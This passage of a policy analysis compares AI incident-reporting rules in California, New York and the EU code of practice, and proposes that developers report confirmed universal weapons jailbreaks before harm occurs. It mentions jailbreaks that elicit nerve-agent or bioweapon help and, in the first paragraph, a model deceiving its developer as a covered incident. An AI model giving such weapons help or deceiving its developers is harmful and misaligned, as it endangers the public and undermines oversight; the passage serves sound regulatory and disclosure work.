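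California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model's weights or by losing control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain a nerve agent, and reports it without harming anyone, has caused none of these incidents. A jailbreak that helped someone commit a single murder might not qualify either, because the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's law largely follows California's but has a much shorter deadline.

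The European code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting a model's risks, and update it if they have grounds to think the justification no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well be such grounds. So the code may require a developer to tell the Office about a jailbreak before anyone gets hurt, by updating this report rather than by reporting an incident.

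Filing a report through FLARE-AI does not satisfy these rules. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a coordination tool, and it doesn't format reports for particular regulators.

Because the reporting duties mostly apply only after harm has occurred, a government may not learn of the most dangerous jailbreaks until after an attack. Legislators could require developers to report any universal weapons jailbreak that their own staff have confirmed, even if nobody has misused it. Such reports would be rare enough for officials to read, and would let them check whether other companies' models had the same flaw. But a developer might avoid confirming a jailbreak so that it doesn't have to report it. Legislators could make that harder by starting the reporting period when the company receives credible evidence, instead of when it finishes its own tests.
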